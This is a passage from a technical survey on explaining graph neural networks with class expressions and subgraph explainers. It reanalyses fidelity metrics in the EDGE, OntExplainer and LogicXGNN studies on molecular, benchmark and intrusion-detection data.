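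| Data set | Nodes | Edges | What the network predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFB | 2,548 | 15,700 | Whether a member of a research institute belongs to its largest group |
| Mutag | 22,372 | 40,666 | Whether a molecule is mutagenic |
| BGS | 101,451 | 276,173 | Which of two types, fluvial or glacial, a unit of rock belongs to |

The teacher was a relational graph convolutional network (RGCN), which has separate weights for each type of edge. Its validation accuracy was 94% on AIFB, 72% on Mutag and 93% on BGS. CELOE and EvoLearner learned class expressions from the network's predictions on the training set. The two subgraph explainers were PGExplainer, which trains a second neural network to pick out important edges, and SubgraphX, which searches for an important subgraph around each node separately.

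The results are averages over five runs. A, P and R stand for accuracy, precision and recall. Each measure has two columns, one that compares the explainer with the true labels and one that compares it with the network. The column "A (network)" is therefore output fidelity for the two class expression learners:

| Data set | Explainer | A (truth) | A (network) | P (truth) | P (network) | R (truth) | R (network) | F1 (truth) | F1 (network) |
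|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFB | CELOE | 0.722 | 0.739 | 0.647 | 0.682 | 0.733 | 0.743 | 0.688 | 0.711 |
| AIFB | EvoLearner | 0.650 | 0.667 | 0.546 | 0.567 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.699 | 0.716 |
| AIFB | PGExplainer | 0.861 | 0.900 | 0.797 | 0.851 | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.849 | 0.894 |
| AIFB | SubgraphX | 0.800 | 0.839 | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.784 | 0.829 |
| Mutag | CELOE | 0.682 | 0.682 | 0.689 | 0.686 | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.798 | 0.794 |
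| Mutag | EvoLearner | 0.718 | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.695 | 0.969 | 0.956 | 0.819 | 0.802 |
| Mutag | PGExplainer | 0.603 | 0.756 | 0.703 | 0.811 | 0.707 | 0.825 | 0.698 | 0.813 |
| Mutag | SubgraphX | 0.579 | 0.744 | 0.688 | 0.812 | 0.676 | 0.803 | 0.674 | 0.802 |
| BGS | CELOE | 0.503 | 0.490 | 0.405 | 0.400 | 0.940 | 0.927 | 0.566 | 0.554 |
| BGS | EvoLearner | 0.538 | 0.538 | 0.427 | 0.435 | 0.940 | 0.947 | 0.584 | 0.586 |
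| BGS | PGExplainer | 0.676 | 0.703 | 0.578 | 0.589 | 0.540 | 0.573 | 0.536 | 0.566 |
| BGS | SubgraphX | 0.655 | 0.697 | 0.527 | 0.561 | 0.580 | 0.629 | 0.537 | 0.580 |

Sapkota and colleagues conclude that subgraph explainers have higher fidelity and often higher precision, while class expressions have higher recall. They attribute the higher recall to the richer language of class expressions, where "or" and counting let one expression cover many cases. The class expression learners were also faster, taking about a minute on AIFB and Mutag and six minutes on BGS, while PGExplainer needed about two hours on Mutag and twelve on BGS.

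### Labels that pass through the network

A class expression labels a node by either covering it or not, but a subgraph does not assign a label by itself, and Sapkota and colleagues do not describe how they obtained one. According to the study's code repository, ds-jrg's *EDGE*, they adapted both subgraph explainers from the Deep Graph Library (DGL), a software package for graph neural networks. DGL's *HeteroPGExplainer* returns edge weights and the class probabilities that the network computes on the masked graph, according to its documentation. The "prediction" is therefore the network's own output on a reduced input. DGL's SubgraphX returns only the nodes of the most important subgraph, so its label most likely also comes from running the network on them.

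If so, the fidelity column measures two different things. For CELOE and EvoLearner, it shows how often a separate classifier matches the network, while for PGExplainer and SubgraphX, it shows how often the network gives the same label after losing part of its input. A subgraph explainer that kept every edge and node would score 100% without explaining anything. So the subgraph scores are not evidence that studying the subgraphs would help a person predict the network's labels better than studying the class expression would.

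### Comparing the learners with a constant answer

The comparison with the subgraph explainers may be uneven, but the scores of CELOE and EvoLearner still need explaining. Sapkota and colleagues do not report how many test cases the network labelled "yes", which a reader needs in order to judge them. The share p follows from the other figures. The student disagrees with the network on the "yes" cases it misses, which make up p(1 − R) of all cases, and on those it wrongly adds, which make up pR(1/P − 1). Together these are the 1 − A cases of disagreement, so

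p = (1 − A) / ((1 − R) + R(1/P − 1))

For EvoLearner on Mutag, this gives 0.306 / (0.044 + 0.420), or 0.66, so a student that always answered "yes" would agree with the network on about 66% of the molecules. On AIFB and BGS, p is about 0.43 and 0.35, so the best constant answer is "no", which agrees with the network about 57% and 65% of the time, respectively.

The sizes of the test sets are also missing, but they can be inferred from the accuracies. Up to rounding, every accuracy is a multiple of 1/180 for AIFB, 1/340 for Mutag and 1/145 for BGS, which fits five runs on test sets of 36, 68 and 29 cases. These sizes are about a fifth of the 176, 340 and 146 labelled cases listed in the University of Mannheim's sw4ml benchmark.

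With these figures, one can add the constant answer, the margin of error and an approximate kappa:

| | AIFB | Mutag | BGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 36 | 68 | 29 |
| Best constant answer | 57% | 66% | 65% |
| CELOE, fidelity (kappa) | 74% (0.47) | 68% (0.15) | 49% (0.14) |
| EvoLearner, fidelity (kappa) | 67% (0.37) | 69% (0.17) | 54% (0.20) |
| PGExplainer, agreement (kappa) | 90% (0.80) | 76% (0.45) | 70% (0.35) |
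| SubgraphX, agreement (kappa) | 84% (0.68) | 74% (0.43) | 70% (0.35) |
| 95% margin, in percentage points | ±10 to 15 | ±10 to 11 | ±17 to 18 |

The kappas could be off by a few hundredths because they are calculated from precision and recall averaged over runs. The margins treat the five runs as one test because each data set comes with a fixed test set. Repeating the experiment averages out the randomness of training but adds no new test cases.

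The class expressions clearly carry information about the network only on AIFB, and even there EvoLearner's lead over the constant answer is within the margin of error. On Mutag, EvoLearner agrees with the network 69.4% of the time, which is about two molecules out of 68 better than "always yes". Its F1 score there is 0.802, and "always yes" would score about 0.80.

On BGS, both learners agree with the network less often than a baseline that always answers "no". In a typical run, the network answers "yes" for about 10 of the 29 rock units. EvoLearner answers "yes" for about 23, including nearly all of those 10. This suggests that its recall reaches 95% because the expressions cover most of the cases, which is a simpler explanation than the richness of the language. On Mutag, both learners answer "yes" for about 91% of the molecules.

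Kappa is still positive on BGS because it compares the student with a random guesser that answers "yes" equally often, and such a guesser would agree with the network on only 42% of the units. The network answers "yes" on about 36% of all units and on about 44% of those where EvoLearner answers "yes", so the expression contains a little information, but too little to be a useful description. With 29 test cases, even this small gain may be due to chance.

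### A second network, nearly the same students

Sapkota and colleagues also tested a relational graph attention network (RGAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The results, listed in their code repository, weaken the conclusion that subgraph explainers have higher fidelity. On AIFB, CELOE's fidelity was 74.4%, compared with 68.9% for PGExplainer and 66.7% for SubgraphX. On BGS, all four explainers scored between 53% and 57%, below the score of about 63% that always giving the same answer would have achieved.

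In the repository's figures for AIFB, CELOE has the same scores against the true labels for both networks, with an accuracy of 0.722, precision of 0.647, recall of 0.733 and F1 of 0.688. CELOE probably learned the same expression, or one with the same coverage, from both networks. This could be because the learners received the networks' predictions on the training set, and the networks had been trained on most of that set. If a network reproduces its training labels almost perfectly, a student that learns from its predictions is in effect learning from the true labels.

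The same effect may explain a result on Mutag that Sapkota and colleagues attribute to the structure of the data set. EvoLearner matched the true labels 71.8% of the time and the RGCN's predictions 69.4% of the time. The difference is less than two molecules per run, so it could also be due to chance. CELOE had a wider gap with the RGAT, matching the true labels 70.3% of the time and the network's predictions 63.2% of the time.

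One of the expressions in the repository is

(∃hasAtom.Carbon-10) ⊓ (≥10 hasStructure.(¬Non_ar_6c_ring))

The expression covers molecules that have a certain type of carbon atom and at least ten structures other than non-aromatic six-carbon rings. Few structures are likely to be such rings, so the second condition may mostly measure the molecule's size. The network could be responding to size, but an expression with a kappa below 0.2 would be poor evidence of that.

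The study shows that two standard learners, on these three data sets, produced expressions that explain little about the network. Class expressions in general might still do better, since the poor results may be due to the logic, the ontologies or the search. It would be easy to try learning from predictions on nodes outside the network's training set and scoring candidates by balanced accuracy.

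### How newer methods report fidelity

Most recent logic-based explainers do not use ontologies. They learn their own vocabulary from the network, which makes it less clear what a fidelity score refers to. In GLGExplainer, by Azzolin and colleagues, a local explainer first marks important subgraphs. The method then groups similar subgraphs into "concepts", trains a small neural network to predict the teacher's label from the concepts in each graph, and extracts a formula from that small network. The published fidelity scores, such as 81% on a set of 4,337 molecules called Mutagenicity, measure how often the small network agrees with the teacher, not how often the formula does. The formula's fidelity can be lower. When Azzolin and colleagues removed a step that forces every subgraph into exactly one concept, the small network kept its high fidelity but the formulas no longer matched the teacher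 well.

Users see neither the small network nor the concepts. They see a formula in which a drawing of one typical subgraph stands for each concept. Geng and colleagues therefore propose data-grounded fidelity, which tests the explanation in this final form:

1. For each test graph, a program searches for the subgraphs that the user would see.
2. It evaluates the rule for each class on the result.
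3. The graph counts as a match only if exactly one class rule applies and its class is the network's prediction. If no rule applies, or several do, the graph counts as a mismatch.
4. The program adds up the matches, with weights that keep a large class from dominating the score.

In symbols, where w is the weight of the class that the network predicts for graph G:

data-grounded fidelity = Σ w · [rule label of G = network's label of G] / Σ w

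The square brackets stand for 1 if the labels match and 0 if they do not. Geng and colleagues compared the original and the data-grounded scores of GLGExplainer and GraphTrail, a 2024 method that also builds formulas over learned concepts. They tested their own method, LogicXGNN, only in the data-grounded form. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs:

| Data set | GLGExplainer, concepts | GLGExplainer, grounded | GraphTrail, concepts | GraphTrail, grounded | LogicXGNN, grounded |
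|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 82.7 |
| BBBP | 52.5 | no rules | 97.2 | 50.0 | 85.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2 | 39.0 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| NCI1 | 58.1 | 9.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB | 53.5 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 35.4 | 74.2 |

GraphTrail's largest drop is on BBBP, a set of molecules labelled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain. Its score fell from an average of 97.2% to exactly 50.0% in every run. Its drawings for BBBP were chemically impossible, so they matched no molecule and the rule always gave the same answer. Geng and colleagues traced the fault to a function that attaches atom types to the wrong nodes when it turns a concept back into a drawing. The score in concept space was not affected because it never used the drawings. The 50.0% score suggests that the two classes are weighted equally on BBBP, in which case a constant answer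 would score 50%.

The comparison puts the older methods at some disadvantage. Their drawings count as a match only if they occur exactly in a test graph, although each was meant only as a typical example of its concept. LogicXGNN's patterns can also match through learned conditions such as "exactly one oxygen in this position". Counting these conditions is fair because they are part of the explanation users receive, but some of LogicXGNN's advantage comes from giving general definitions rather than examples. Geng and colleagues also report the best result over several depths of the decision tree that produces the rules, which may inflate their scores slightly.

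LogicXGNN learns its rules only from training graphs that the network classifies correctly. *Extracting Interpretable Logic Rules from Graph Neural Networks* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version that fitted its decision trees to the data set's labels instead of the network's predictions, and presents it as an advantage that the rules could classify better than the network. The 2026 version fits the trees to the predictions, which suits an explanation better, but the network's mistakes on training graphs still do not affect the rules. A user who wants to find those mistakes should measure fidelity separately on the graphs that the network gets wrong.

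For node classification, *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) selects representative nodes and has a language model write a rule for the nodes that resemble each one. The model writes each rule as a short Python program, revises it until it matches the network's predictions well enough on validation nodes, and then translates it into English. Running the program on held-out nodes measures the program's fidelity, but users read the translation, which can introduce errors. Cavalcante and Rocha criticise LogicXGNN's subgraphs for including details specific to single nodes, and report that their own rules are compact and highly faithful to the network.

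Class expressions largely avoid a gap between the explanation that is tested and the one that is displayed, because the user reads the same formula that the instance checker evaluates. A gap still arises if a language model paraphrases the expression, or if the checker and the reader treat missing facts differently.

### What to report beside a fidelity score

The most useful addition would be a single line giving the number of test cases in which both the student and the network predict "yes", both predict "no", only the student predicts "yes", and only the network predicts "yes". Readers could calculate every measure in this section from these four counts, including kappa and the constant answer's score, without having to reconstruct the counts as they must for the EDGE study. With more than two classes, a table of the student's labels against the network's serves the same purpose.

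Researchers should report the number of distinct test cases alongside the number of runs, and base the margin of error on the number of distinct cases. To compare two students on the same cases, they should count the cases where only one student agrees with the network, because only those cases affect which student agrees more often.

If the network is retrained for each run, the student learns from a different network each time, and an average over the runs can hide differences between the explanations. On Mutagenicity, Geng and colleagues report that 67% of LogicXGNN's subgraphs recurred in all three runs, compared with 38% of GraphTrail's. A paper on class expressions could print the expression from every run, along with its length and how the reasoner treats missing facts.

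The AIFB results suggest another baseline, a student trained on the true labels with the same ontology and search. If this student agrees with the network as often as the one trained on the network's predictions, the fidelity score is not evidence that the explanation has captured anything specific to this network.

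## The mutagenicity study: class expressions combined with important subgraphs

A student can match a network's labels and still rely on different parts of the input. In their 2021 study of mutagenic molecules, Himmelhuber and colleagues tried to guard against this by combining class expressions with a local explainer. GNNExplainer marked the important part of each molecule, and DL-Learner learned some of its expressions from the marked parts alone. A program then checked whether each expression referred to parts GNNExplainer had marked. In her thesis, Himmelhuber calls the method OntExplainer and also applies it to security alerts in an industrial network.

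### From the network to an explanation

The teacher is a three-layer graph convolutional network that predicts whether a compound causes mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. It is a message-passing network in which each layer takes a weighted sum of each atom's vector and its neighbours' vectors.

For each prediction, GNNExplainer returns an edge mask, which marks a small set of bonds, and a feature mask, which marks a small set of node features (here, chemical elements). Of the 530 molecules used for learning and the 800 used for testing, half were predicted "mutagenic" and half "non-mutagenic".

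The mapping algorithm writes each molecule into the ontology twice, once as a whole and once with only the parts inside the masks. The code that detects substructures also runs on the masked version, so it finds a ring there only if GNNExplainer marked all the ring's bonds. DL-Learner then learns two kinds of expression, both from the network's labels:

| | Input-output classes | Importance classes |
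|---|---|---|
| Learned from | Whole molecules | Masked molecules |
| Describe | What molecules with the same predicted label have in common | What the marked parts of these molecules have in common |
| Example for "mutagenic" | hasStructure some Phenanthrene | hasAtom some Nitrogen |

Both kinds of class are global because DL-Learner learns them from many molecules and they can apply to any molecule. However, only an input-output class is a student in the usual sense, since it describes the inputs that lead to a label, while an importance class summarises many local explanations.

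Both kinds also explain single predictions. The user receives the expressions that cover the whole molecule, each with its justification and a score for its overlap with the masks. On average, a mutagenic prediction gets more than five such explanations and a non-mutagenic one gets about three.

The reasoner uses only the pool for the predicted label, so the explanations never give evidence against the prediction. The expression "hasStructure some Carbon_6_ring" is in both pools, as an input-output class for "mutagenic" and an importance class for "non-mutagenic", so a molecule with a six-carbon ring gets this same explanation whichever label the network predicts.

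### Fidelity in words and in the formula

Himmelhuber and colleagues define fidelity in words as the accuracy of the student with respect to the teacher, which is output fidelity. Their formula measures something else, the mask overlap. In simpler notation, for an expression C that covers a molecule x, it is

overlap(C, x) = |P ∩ M| / |P|

P is the set of bonds or node features that the justification for "x belongs to C" uses, and M is the set that GNNExplainer marked. For example, "hasStructure some Methyl" may apply to a molecule whose methyl group consists of edge_1_2, edge_1_3 and edge_1_4. If M contains the first two edges but not the third, the overlap is 2/3, or 0.67. For an expression such as "hasAtom some Nitrogen", P contains a single atom, so the overlap for each molecule is either 0 or 1.

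Neither the network's label nor the student's label occurs in the formula. Two of the expressions show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Expression | Pool | Molecules covered | Output fidelity | Average mask overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hasAtom some Carbon | Mutagenic | 100% | 50% | 0.96 or more |
| hasAtom some Phosphorus | Non-mutagenic | 4% | At most 54% | 1.00 |

The output fidelities follow from the coverage and the even split between the two labels. Neither expression does much better than always giving the same label, yet both have an almost perfect overlap. Overlap is calculated only on covered molecules, so the molecules an expression misses don't lower it. Marked parts that aren't in the expression don't lower it either, so every expression would have an overlap of 1 if GNNExplainer marked the entire molecule.

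The formula also doesn't work for class expressions that require something to be absent. To prove that a molecule has no nitrogen dioxide group, a reasoner needs facts about every part of the molecule, so the overlap would be the share of the molecule inside the mask.

In her thesis, Himmelhuber uses "fidelity" for three measures: mask overlap for OntExplainer, label agreement for a decision-tree method, and, for local explainers, the change in the network's output on a marked subgraph. She calls label agreement "a very simplified notion of fidelity". Mask overlap could usefully supplement label agreement, but the study uses overlap instead.

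### The results

The table gives averages over the expressions in each group, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Group | Number | Accuracy | Entailment rate | Mask overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output, mutagenic | 10 | 0.56 (0.04) | 0.64 (0.30) | 0.88 (0.12) |
| Input-output, non-mutagenic | 5 | 0.59 (0.03) | 0.09 (0.04) | 0.82 (0.12) |
| Importance, mutagenic | 4 | 0.77 (0.06) | 0.86 (0.15) | 0.99 (0.01) |
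| Importance, non-mutagenic | 7 | 0.56 (0.01) | 0.41 (0.25) | 0.81 (0.05) |

"Accuracy" here is the share of DL-Learner's examples for which the expression matches the network's label. For the input-output classes, this is the fidelity that Himmelhuber and colleagues define in words, but measured on the examples used for learning. The accuracies for these classes are 56% and 59%, only slightly better than the 50% that always giving the same answer would achieve.

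The two groups of input-output classes have these low figures for different reasons. The non-mutagenic expressions cover only 9% of the molecules on average. An accuracy of 59% is about the highest possible with such low coverage, so the network must label almost all the molecules they cover non-mutagenic. The mutagenic expressions cover 64%, but the network labels only about 55% of those molecules mutagenic. Both calculations assume that the expressions cover similar shares of the learning and test molecules. The non-mutagenic expressions are therefore far better partial explanations, although their mask overlap is lower, at 0.82 compared with 0.88.

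### The argument for using both methods

Himmelhuber and colleagues compare their hybrid with each of its parts. With GNNExplainer alone, users must recognise the chemical groups in a drawing themselves. DL-Learner alone, used as a classifier in place of the network, is less accurate and gives only one expression for all molecules. If DL-Learner explains the network from its inputs and outputs only, the explanation doesn't use the network's inner workings and has no score to indicate whether it is reliable.

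Their main example of what the hybrid adds is phenanthrene, a known sign of mutagenicity that users could not identify from GNNExplainer's output. But "hasStructure some Phenanthrene" is an input-output class, which DL-Learner found from whole molecules and the ontology without any masks. The example is therefore a good argument for adding an ontology to GNNExplainer, but it gives no reason to add GNNExplainer to DL-Learner.

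Himmelhuber makes a similar comparison in her thesis, using statements from the chemical literature, for example that carbon rings and nitrogen dioxide groups indicate mutagenicity. With the ontology, OntExplainer's expressions cover all of these statements, compared with only 47% without it. This shows that the ontology helps to express what chemists know, but not whether the network uses the same knowledge. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) also caution in *B-XAIC Dataset* that such experimental labels may depend on subtler factors than the known patterns, so nobody can be certain which part of a molecule is responsible for its label.

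The argument for the masks rests mainly on the 77% average accuracy of the importance classes for "mutagenic". In the thesis, these four classes are "hasAtom some Carbon", "hasAtom some Hydrogen", "hasAtom some Nitrogen" and "hasAtom some Oxygen". Every molecule contains carbon, so on whole molecules the carbon expression would agree with the network exactly half the time. But four values with an average of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.06 cannot include one below about 0.65, so the 77% must be the accuracy on masked molecules.

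For example, suppose GNNExplainer marks carbon in 90% of the molecules the network labels mutagenic and in 36% of the others. In the masked data, "hasAtom some Carbon" then matches the network's label 77% of the time. This real regularity in GNNExplainer's output may reveal something about the network, but the carbon expression is still useless for explaining a single molecule's label.

These four expressions have high overlap for a similar reason. Carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen are the elements that GNNExplainer marks in the published example. DL-Learner learned the expressions from GNNExplainer's masks, and the formula scored them against more GNNExplainer masks. Any tendency of GNNExplainer, such as a tendency to mark common elements, therefore raises the score whether or not it reflects the network. For "non-mutagenic", the importance classes do no better than the input-output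 classes on either measure.

### The correlation between accuracy and overlap

Himmelhuber and colleagues report a correlation of 88% between accuracy and mask overlap for the importance classes, and 50% for all expressions together. They conclude that choosing expressions by accuracy leads to reliable explanations.

The 88% correlation comes from only 11 expressions, four mutagenic and seven non-mutagenic. The mutagenic ones score higher on both measures, with 0.77 and 0.99 compared with 0.56 and 0.81. Even if accuracy and overlap were unrelated within each group, this difference would produce a correlation of between 0.85 and 0.88, given the averages and standard deviations in the table. The published figure is therefore no evidence that, among expressions for the same label, the more accurate ones overlap more with the masks.

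The same calculation for all 26 expressions gives a correlation of about 0.4 from the differences between the four groups alone, so these differences account for most of the 50%. A better test would calculate the correlation separately for each label and each kind of expression, but the results would be very uncertain because each group has only four to ten expressions.

### Right and wrong predictions

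Himmelhuber and colleagues also compared the overlap for correct and incorrect predictions on the 800 test molecules:

| Network's prediction | Molecules | Average mask overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic, correct | 371 | 0.96 |
| Mutagenic, wrong | 29 | 0.66 |
| Non-mutagenic, correct | 374 | 0.82 |
| Non-mutagenic, wrong | 26 | 0.44 |

The gaps of 30 and 38 percentage points are the most interesting result of the study. Himmelhuber and colleagues take them as a sign that the metric is valid, but that doesn't follow if the metric is meant to measure fidelity. A network computes its wrong predictions in the same way as its right ones, so a faithful explanation of a mistake should score as high as any other. The gaps do suggest that mask overlap could help detect mistakes.

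How well it would do so depends on the distribution of the scores, which can't be inferred from the averages. As a rough guide, if each molecule scored either 0 or 1, about 15 correct and 10 wrong mutagenic predictions would score 0. A user who checked these 25 would find that 40% were mistakes, compared with 7% of all mutagenic predictions, but would miss 19 of the 29 mistakes. Among the non-mutagenic predictions, 82 would score 0, and 18% of those would be mistakes.

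The counts also don't match the accuracy reported for the network. It is right on 745 of the 800 molecules, or 93%, but Himmelhuber and colleagues put its accuracy at 78% when they compare it with DL-Learner, and cite 85% elsewhere in the same paper. The thesis repeats the comparison with 85% in place of 78%.

Part of the difference may come from molecules that the network was trained on. According to the thesis, the network's data was split into 3,469 training, 434 validation and 434 test molecules, so only 868 were outside the training set. The study of the expressions used 1,330 molecules in total. If the 530 and the 800 do not overlap, at least 462 of them came from the training set, where the network's accuracy is likely to be higher.

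If the network is 93% accurate, the expression that best matches its predictions may be one that Himmelhuber and colleagues used only for comparison. DL-Learner's standalone expression, which combines nitrogen dioxide and fused rings with "or", gives the true label in 65.76% of cases. If both accuracies hold on the same molecules, this expression agrees with the network on between 59% and 73% of them. The average agreement for the ten mutagenic input-output classes is 56%.

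### Alerts in an industrial network

Himmelhuber, Dold and colleagues (2022) applied the method to intrusion detection in *Detection, Explanation and Filtering of Cyber Attacks Combining Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic Methods*, and the thesis includes the same experiment. They used a small demonstration plant with a conveyor belt, a camera, sensors and several computers. A knowledge graph combined the plant's engineering data with records of its network traffic and application activity. It had 4,347 nodes and 37 types of edge, such as "reads" and "initiated from".

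A two-layer network of the GraphSAGE type learned which edges are likely when the plant runs normally. Each new event, such as an application reading a variable, is a possible edge, and the system raises an alert if the network considers it unlikely. The researchers then staged attacks of five kinds. One was sniffing, in which an application reads data that it has no normal use for. DL-Learner received suspicious events as positive examples and comparable normal events as negative ones, and it produced 16 expressions. One for sniffing is

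(dataevent_client some App4) and (dataevent_variable some (hasDataType some (not DataType_REAL)))

It describes events in which App4 accesses a variable whose data type is other than a real number. A program turns such expressions into English sentences for the security analyst.

The network raised 105 alerts, of which 41 were false. The researchers tested two filters, one that keeps only the alerts that some expression covers and one that also requires a mask overlap above zero:

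| Alerts the analyst sees | Staged attacks | False alerts | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 41 | 61% |
| Only those with an explanation | 64 | 14 | 82% |
| Only those with overlap above zero | 39 | 3 | 93% |

The first filter, which doesn't use the masks, removes an impressive 66% of the false alerts without losing an attack. The second removes 93% of the false alerts but also 25 of the 64 attacks, including 14 of the 18 network scans. Himmelhuber and colleagues therefore suggest using the overlap to decide which alerts to examine first, which seems sensible because analysts mustn't miss attacks.

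But the first filter works only because the expressions don't fully reproduce the network's behaviour. If they did, they would cover all 105 alerts and filter out none. They cover 78, and the 27 they miss are all mistakes by the network. This is probably because the positive examples came from the top of the network's ranking, where most events may have been real attacks. The expressions would then describe attacks better than they describe what the network flags. That makes them useful for checking the network's alerts, but they don't explain why it raised the 27 false ones. The paper also reports no separate set of alerts for testing the expressions, so they may do less well on new kinds of attack.

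In her thesis, Himmelhuber adds that the average overlap is 0.61 for true alerts and 0.07 for false ones, and takes the difference as support for the metric. These averages repeat the result of the second filter, since 39 of 64 true alerts (0.61) and 3 of 41 false ones (0.07) have an overlap above zero. The overlap was therefore close to 1 whenever it was above zero, and the 27 false alerts without an explanation must have counted as zeros. Among the alerts that have an explanation, the gap is smaller, with 61% of the true alerts and 21% of the false ones (3 of 14) scoring above zero.

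### How reliable the masks are

Himmelhuber and colleagues state that their metric assumes GNNExplainer represents the GNN's decisions well. An expression's overlap may be low because of the expression or the mask, and the score does not distinguish between them. For example, the 14 network scans could have been lost because the GNN does not use the port number in the expression, or because GNNExplainer failed to mark it.

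The thesis contains evidence against the assumption. In a separate experiment on the same molecules, Himmelhuber ran a network on only the subgraph that GNNExplainer had marked, and the predicted label changed in 43% of cases. The rate was 40% for PGExplainer and 49% for SubgraphX. If the network gave every marked subgraph the same label, about half of the labels would change. On the security data, GNNExplainer's rate was 38%. The marked part was therefore often not enough to produce the prediction it was supposed to explain. This doesn't prove that the masks are wrong, because a fragment of a molecule is an unusual input and the network may respond to it in odd ways.

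On artificial graphs with planted patterns, one can compare the masks with the right answer. In the thesis, GNNExplainer's F1 scores for finding the planted edges were 0.59 for house shapes, 0.68 for cycles and 0.56 for grids.

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested eight explainers without assuming a right answer. They removed the edges of a graph one by one, starting with those the explainer ranked highest, and compared the drop in the network's output with the drop when they removed edges in random order. The score is the share of steps at which the explainer's order lowers the output more. A random ranking should score about 0.5, or somewhat less, because ties count against the explainer. For features, they replaced values instead of removing edges. On node classification, the results for GNNExplainer and for Input×Gradient, a simple method that multiplies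 each input by the output's sensitivity to it, were:

| Explainer | Edges | Features |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 0.94 |

GNNExplainer ranked features well, but its ranking of edges was hardly better than chance. The benchmark contains no molecules or graph classification, so these results may not apply to the mutagenicity study. If they do, the overlap scores for atoms are more trustworthy than those for rings and other structures, because the latter depend on the edge mask. Unfortunately, the expressions about structures are more informative than those about atoms.

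GNNExplainer's results also vary from run to run, because it starts its search from random values. Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) point out in *GNNX-BENCH* that explainers trained from different random starts produce dissimilar explanations of the same network. They measure similarity as the number of edges two explanations share, divided by the number that occur in at least one. Nerini and colleagues seem to find the opposite, since GNNExplainer's edge weights reach 0.96 on their stability scale, where 1 means identical results.

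The two findings are compatible because that scale compares the weights, not the edges that end up in the explanation. Two masks of unrelated random numbers between 0.45 and 0.55 would also score about 0.96, but their highest-ranked edges would overlap only by chance. Nerini and colleagues advise running GNNExplainer several times before relying on its output, so an overlap score should be averaged over several masks for the same molecule.

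Non-mutagenic predictions raise a more basic problem because there may be no important subgraph to find. Proszewska and colleagues built a benchmark of 50,000 molecules labeled by simple rules, such as whether a molecule contains boron. If a molecule contains no boron, no part of it is more important than any other, so a good explainer should not single out any part. They also note that methods like GNNExplainer look for a mask that preserves the prediction, which is not the same as locating the pattern behind it.

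A network may well label a molecule non-mutagenic because it detects none of the dangerous groups. In that case no subgraph explains the prediction, but GNNExplainer still has to mark one, and in many molecules the most prominent structure is a six-carbon ring. This could explain why "hasStructure some Carbon_6_ring" became an importance class for "non-mutagenic", although on whole molecules the same expression fits the mutagenic label better. It could also partly explain why the overlap is lower for non-mutagenic predictions.

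Despite these weaknesses, the overlap scores are probably not due to chance alone. In the thesis experiment, GNNExplainer's masks left out 69% of the edges on average. A random mask of that size would contain about 31% of the bonds in any given structure, whereas the lowest average overlap in the mutagenicity study is 64%, for "hasStructure some Carbon_5_ring". This comparison is rough, because the masks in the mutagenicity study may have been a different size, and it does not apply to the expressions about atoms. Researchers could make it exact by scoring every expression against random masks of the same size as the real ones.

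## Testing whether the network relies on what the expression says

Changing a graph and running the network again shows which parts of the graph matter to the network more directly than GNNExplainer's masks do. Such experiments are necessary because a class expression can match the network's predictions on every test graph and still describe something that has no effect on them.

### Rival expressions with equal fidelity

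An explanation can have perfect fidelity on the data without mentioning the input the model uses. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves this with a model whose inputs are two numbers, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal in the data. The model outputs "yes" if x₂ is at least 0, and the explanation outputs "yes" if x₁ is at least 0. Their outputs would differ on an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, but no such input occurs in the data.

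The fidelity of a class expression may not show which of two correlated features a network relies on. Suppose that in some data set the molecules with a nitrogen dioxide group are exactly the molecules with a chlorine atom. Then "hasStructure some Nitrogen_dioxide" and "hasAtom some Chlorine" have equal fidelity to any network on that data set, and a larger test set from the same source would not distinguish them. The problem can also arise when the correlation is imperfect. Two expressions that each agree with the network on 97% of the test graphs can differ from each other on up to 6% of them, and may differ far more often on graphs from elsewhere.

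Such ties occur in practice. On BAShapes, an artificial benchmark, Cavalcante and Rocha report that their method and LogicXGNN both reach 100% fidelity, one with six rules and the other with four. A good match on familiar data also does not always carry over to new data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compared neural networks with simplified versions and found that the two agreed less on tests of systematic generalisation than on data like the training set.

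The clearest evidence on graph neural networks comes from McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*. They labelled real molecules by 16 rules of their own, so the right answer was known, and balanced the data over all combinations of the chemical groups in each rule. For one rule, which required a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl group, the network separated the two classes of held-out molecules almost perfectly. The rule, written as a class expression, would therefore have had very high fidelity.

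But the network had learned something other than the rule. McCloskey and colleagues took a molecule that the network scored at 0.97 and inserted one carbon next to the amine. The molecule still satisfied the rule, but its score fell to 0.20. They found at least one such edit for every rule where an attribution method, which divides credit for a prediction among the atoms, had credited the wrong ones.

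A feature is spuriously correlated with the label if it goes along with the label in the data but doesn't determine it. Networks often use such features because they are easier to learn. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) gives the example of digit images converted to graphs, where some patches correlate with the digit but don't determine it. Graph neural networks tend to use these patches because they predict the label so well.

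### The house experiment

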